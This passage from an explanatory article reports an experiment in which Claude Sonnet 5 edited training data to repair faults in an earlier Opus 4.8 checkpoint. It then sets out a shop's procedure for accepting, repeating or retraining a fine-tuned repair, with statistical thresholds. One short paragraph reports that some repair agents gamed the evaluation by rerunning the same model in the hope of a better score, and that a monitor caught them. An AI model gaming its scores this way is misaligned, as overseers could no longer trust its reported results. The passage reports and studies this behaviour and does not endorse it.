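Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet. The checkpoint had received some supervised alignment training but not most of the training Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best, which used about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after full production training, closed 72%.

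Anthropic calls this solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison favours the small dataset, because Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65% and the researchers picked the best of many attempts. Production training must also address faults that the audit didn't measure, such as political bias. Still, the result does suggest that a few thousand examples can achieve a lot in a large model while its post-training is under way. This is closer to what Zhang and colleagues recommend than to patching a finished assistant.

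The study covers only faults that a benchmark or an audit can already measure. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive RL on other tasks, so a developer who trains the model further would have to repeat all the tests.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance.

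### Accept, repeat or retrain

A developer can make the same mistake without meaning to. Suppose a model must fail on fewer than 5% of prompts to pass a test, and its true failure rate is 7%. It will still pass about one in six tests of 100 prompts. If the developer trains ten equally faulty models and gives each a fresh test, there is an 83% chance that at least one passes.

So before training anything, the shop needs to set its limits and the number of attempts it will allow. It might proceed as follows.

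1. **Set the limits.** The assistant might have to apologise for at least 90% of late parcels, in at most 5% of replies to similar messages and in at most 1% of replies to unrelated ones. It might also be allowed to lose at most two points on its older tasks, measured on written answers.
2. **Choose one checkpoint with the validation set.** The shop then gives that checkpoint the final tests once, including real messages that played no part in preparing the repair.
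3. **Accept the repair if it meets every limit with room for sampling error.** On 300 similar messages, eight or fewer unwanted apologies would make the shop 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. On 100 messages, it could allow only one.
4. **Repeat the run if the tests point to something the shop can change.** The table below gives the likeliest changes. Each repeat needs fresh final tests, because the shop has now used the old ones to make a decision.
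5. **Stop patching if the allowed attempts run out, or if the limits turn out to conflict.** The shop should then put its saved examples into a new post-training run, or use the nearest substitute if it lacks the base model and the original data.

| Test result | Change for the next run |
|---|---|
| Good on the shop's own test prompts, poor on real messages | Add kinds of prompt from another source |
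| Unwanted apologies in reply to similar messages | Add contrast examples |
| Worse answers on older tasks | Lower the learning rate or add replay |
| Older tasks unharmed, but the fault remains | Try another training objective, such as one with a KL term |

By this procedure, A3's Qwen repair needs another round because it does well on A3's own queries but much less well on the outside benchmark. The next training set should include requests for feedback and other kinds of query that A3 didn't generate. The Llama repair is a better candidate for a new post-training run, because the settings that protected the model's general ability left most of the sycophancy in place.

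Retraining is also the better choice if every outside test reveals another form of the fault, or if the fault came from examples that a new run could leave out. The retrained model has to pass the same tests as a patched one, since retraining can introduce faults of its own.

The shop's checkpoint B apologised for 91% of late parcels but also in reply to 9% of similar messages. It meets the first limit but not the second, so the shop should add more pairs like the two lamp orders and train again.
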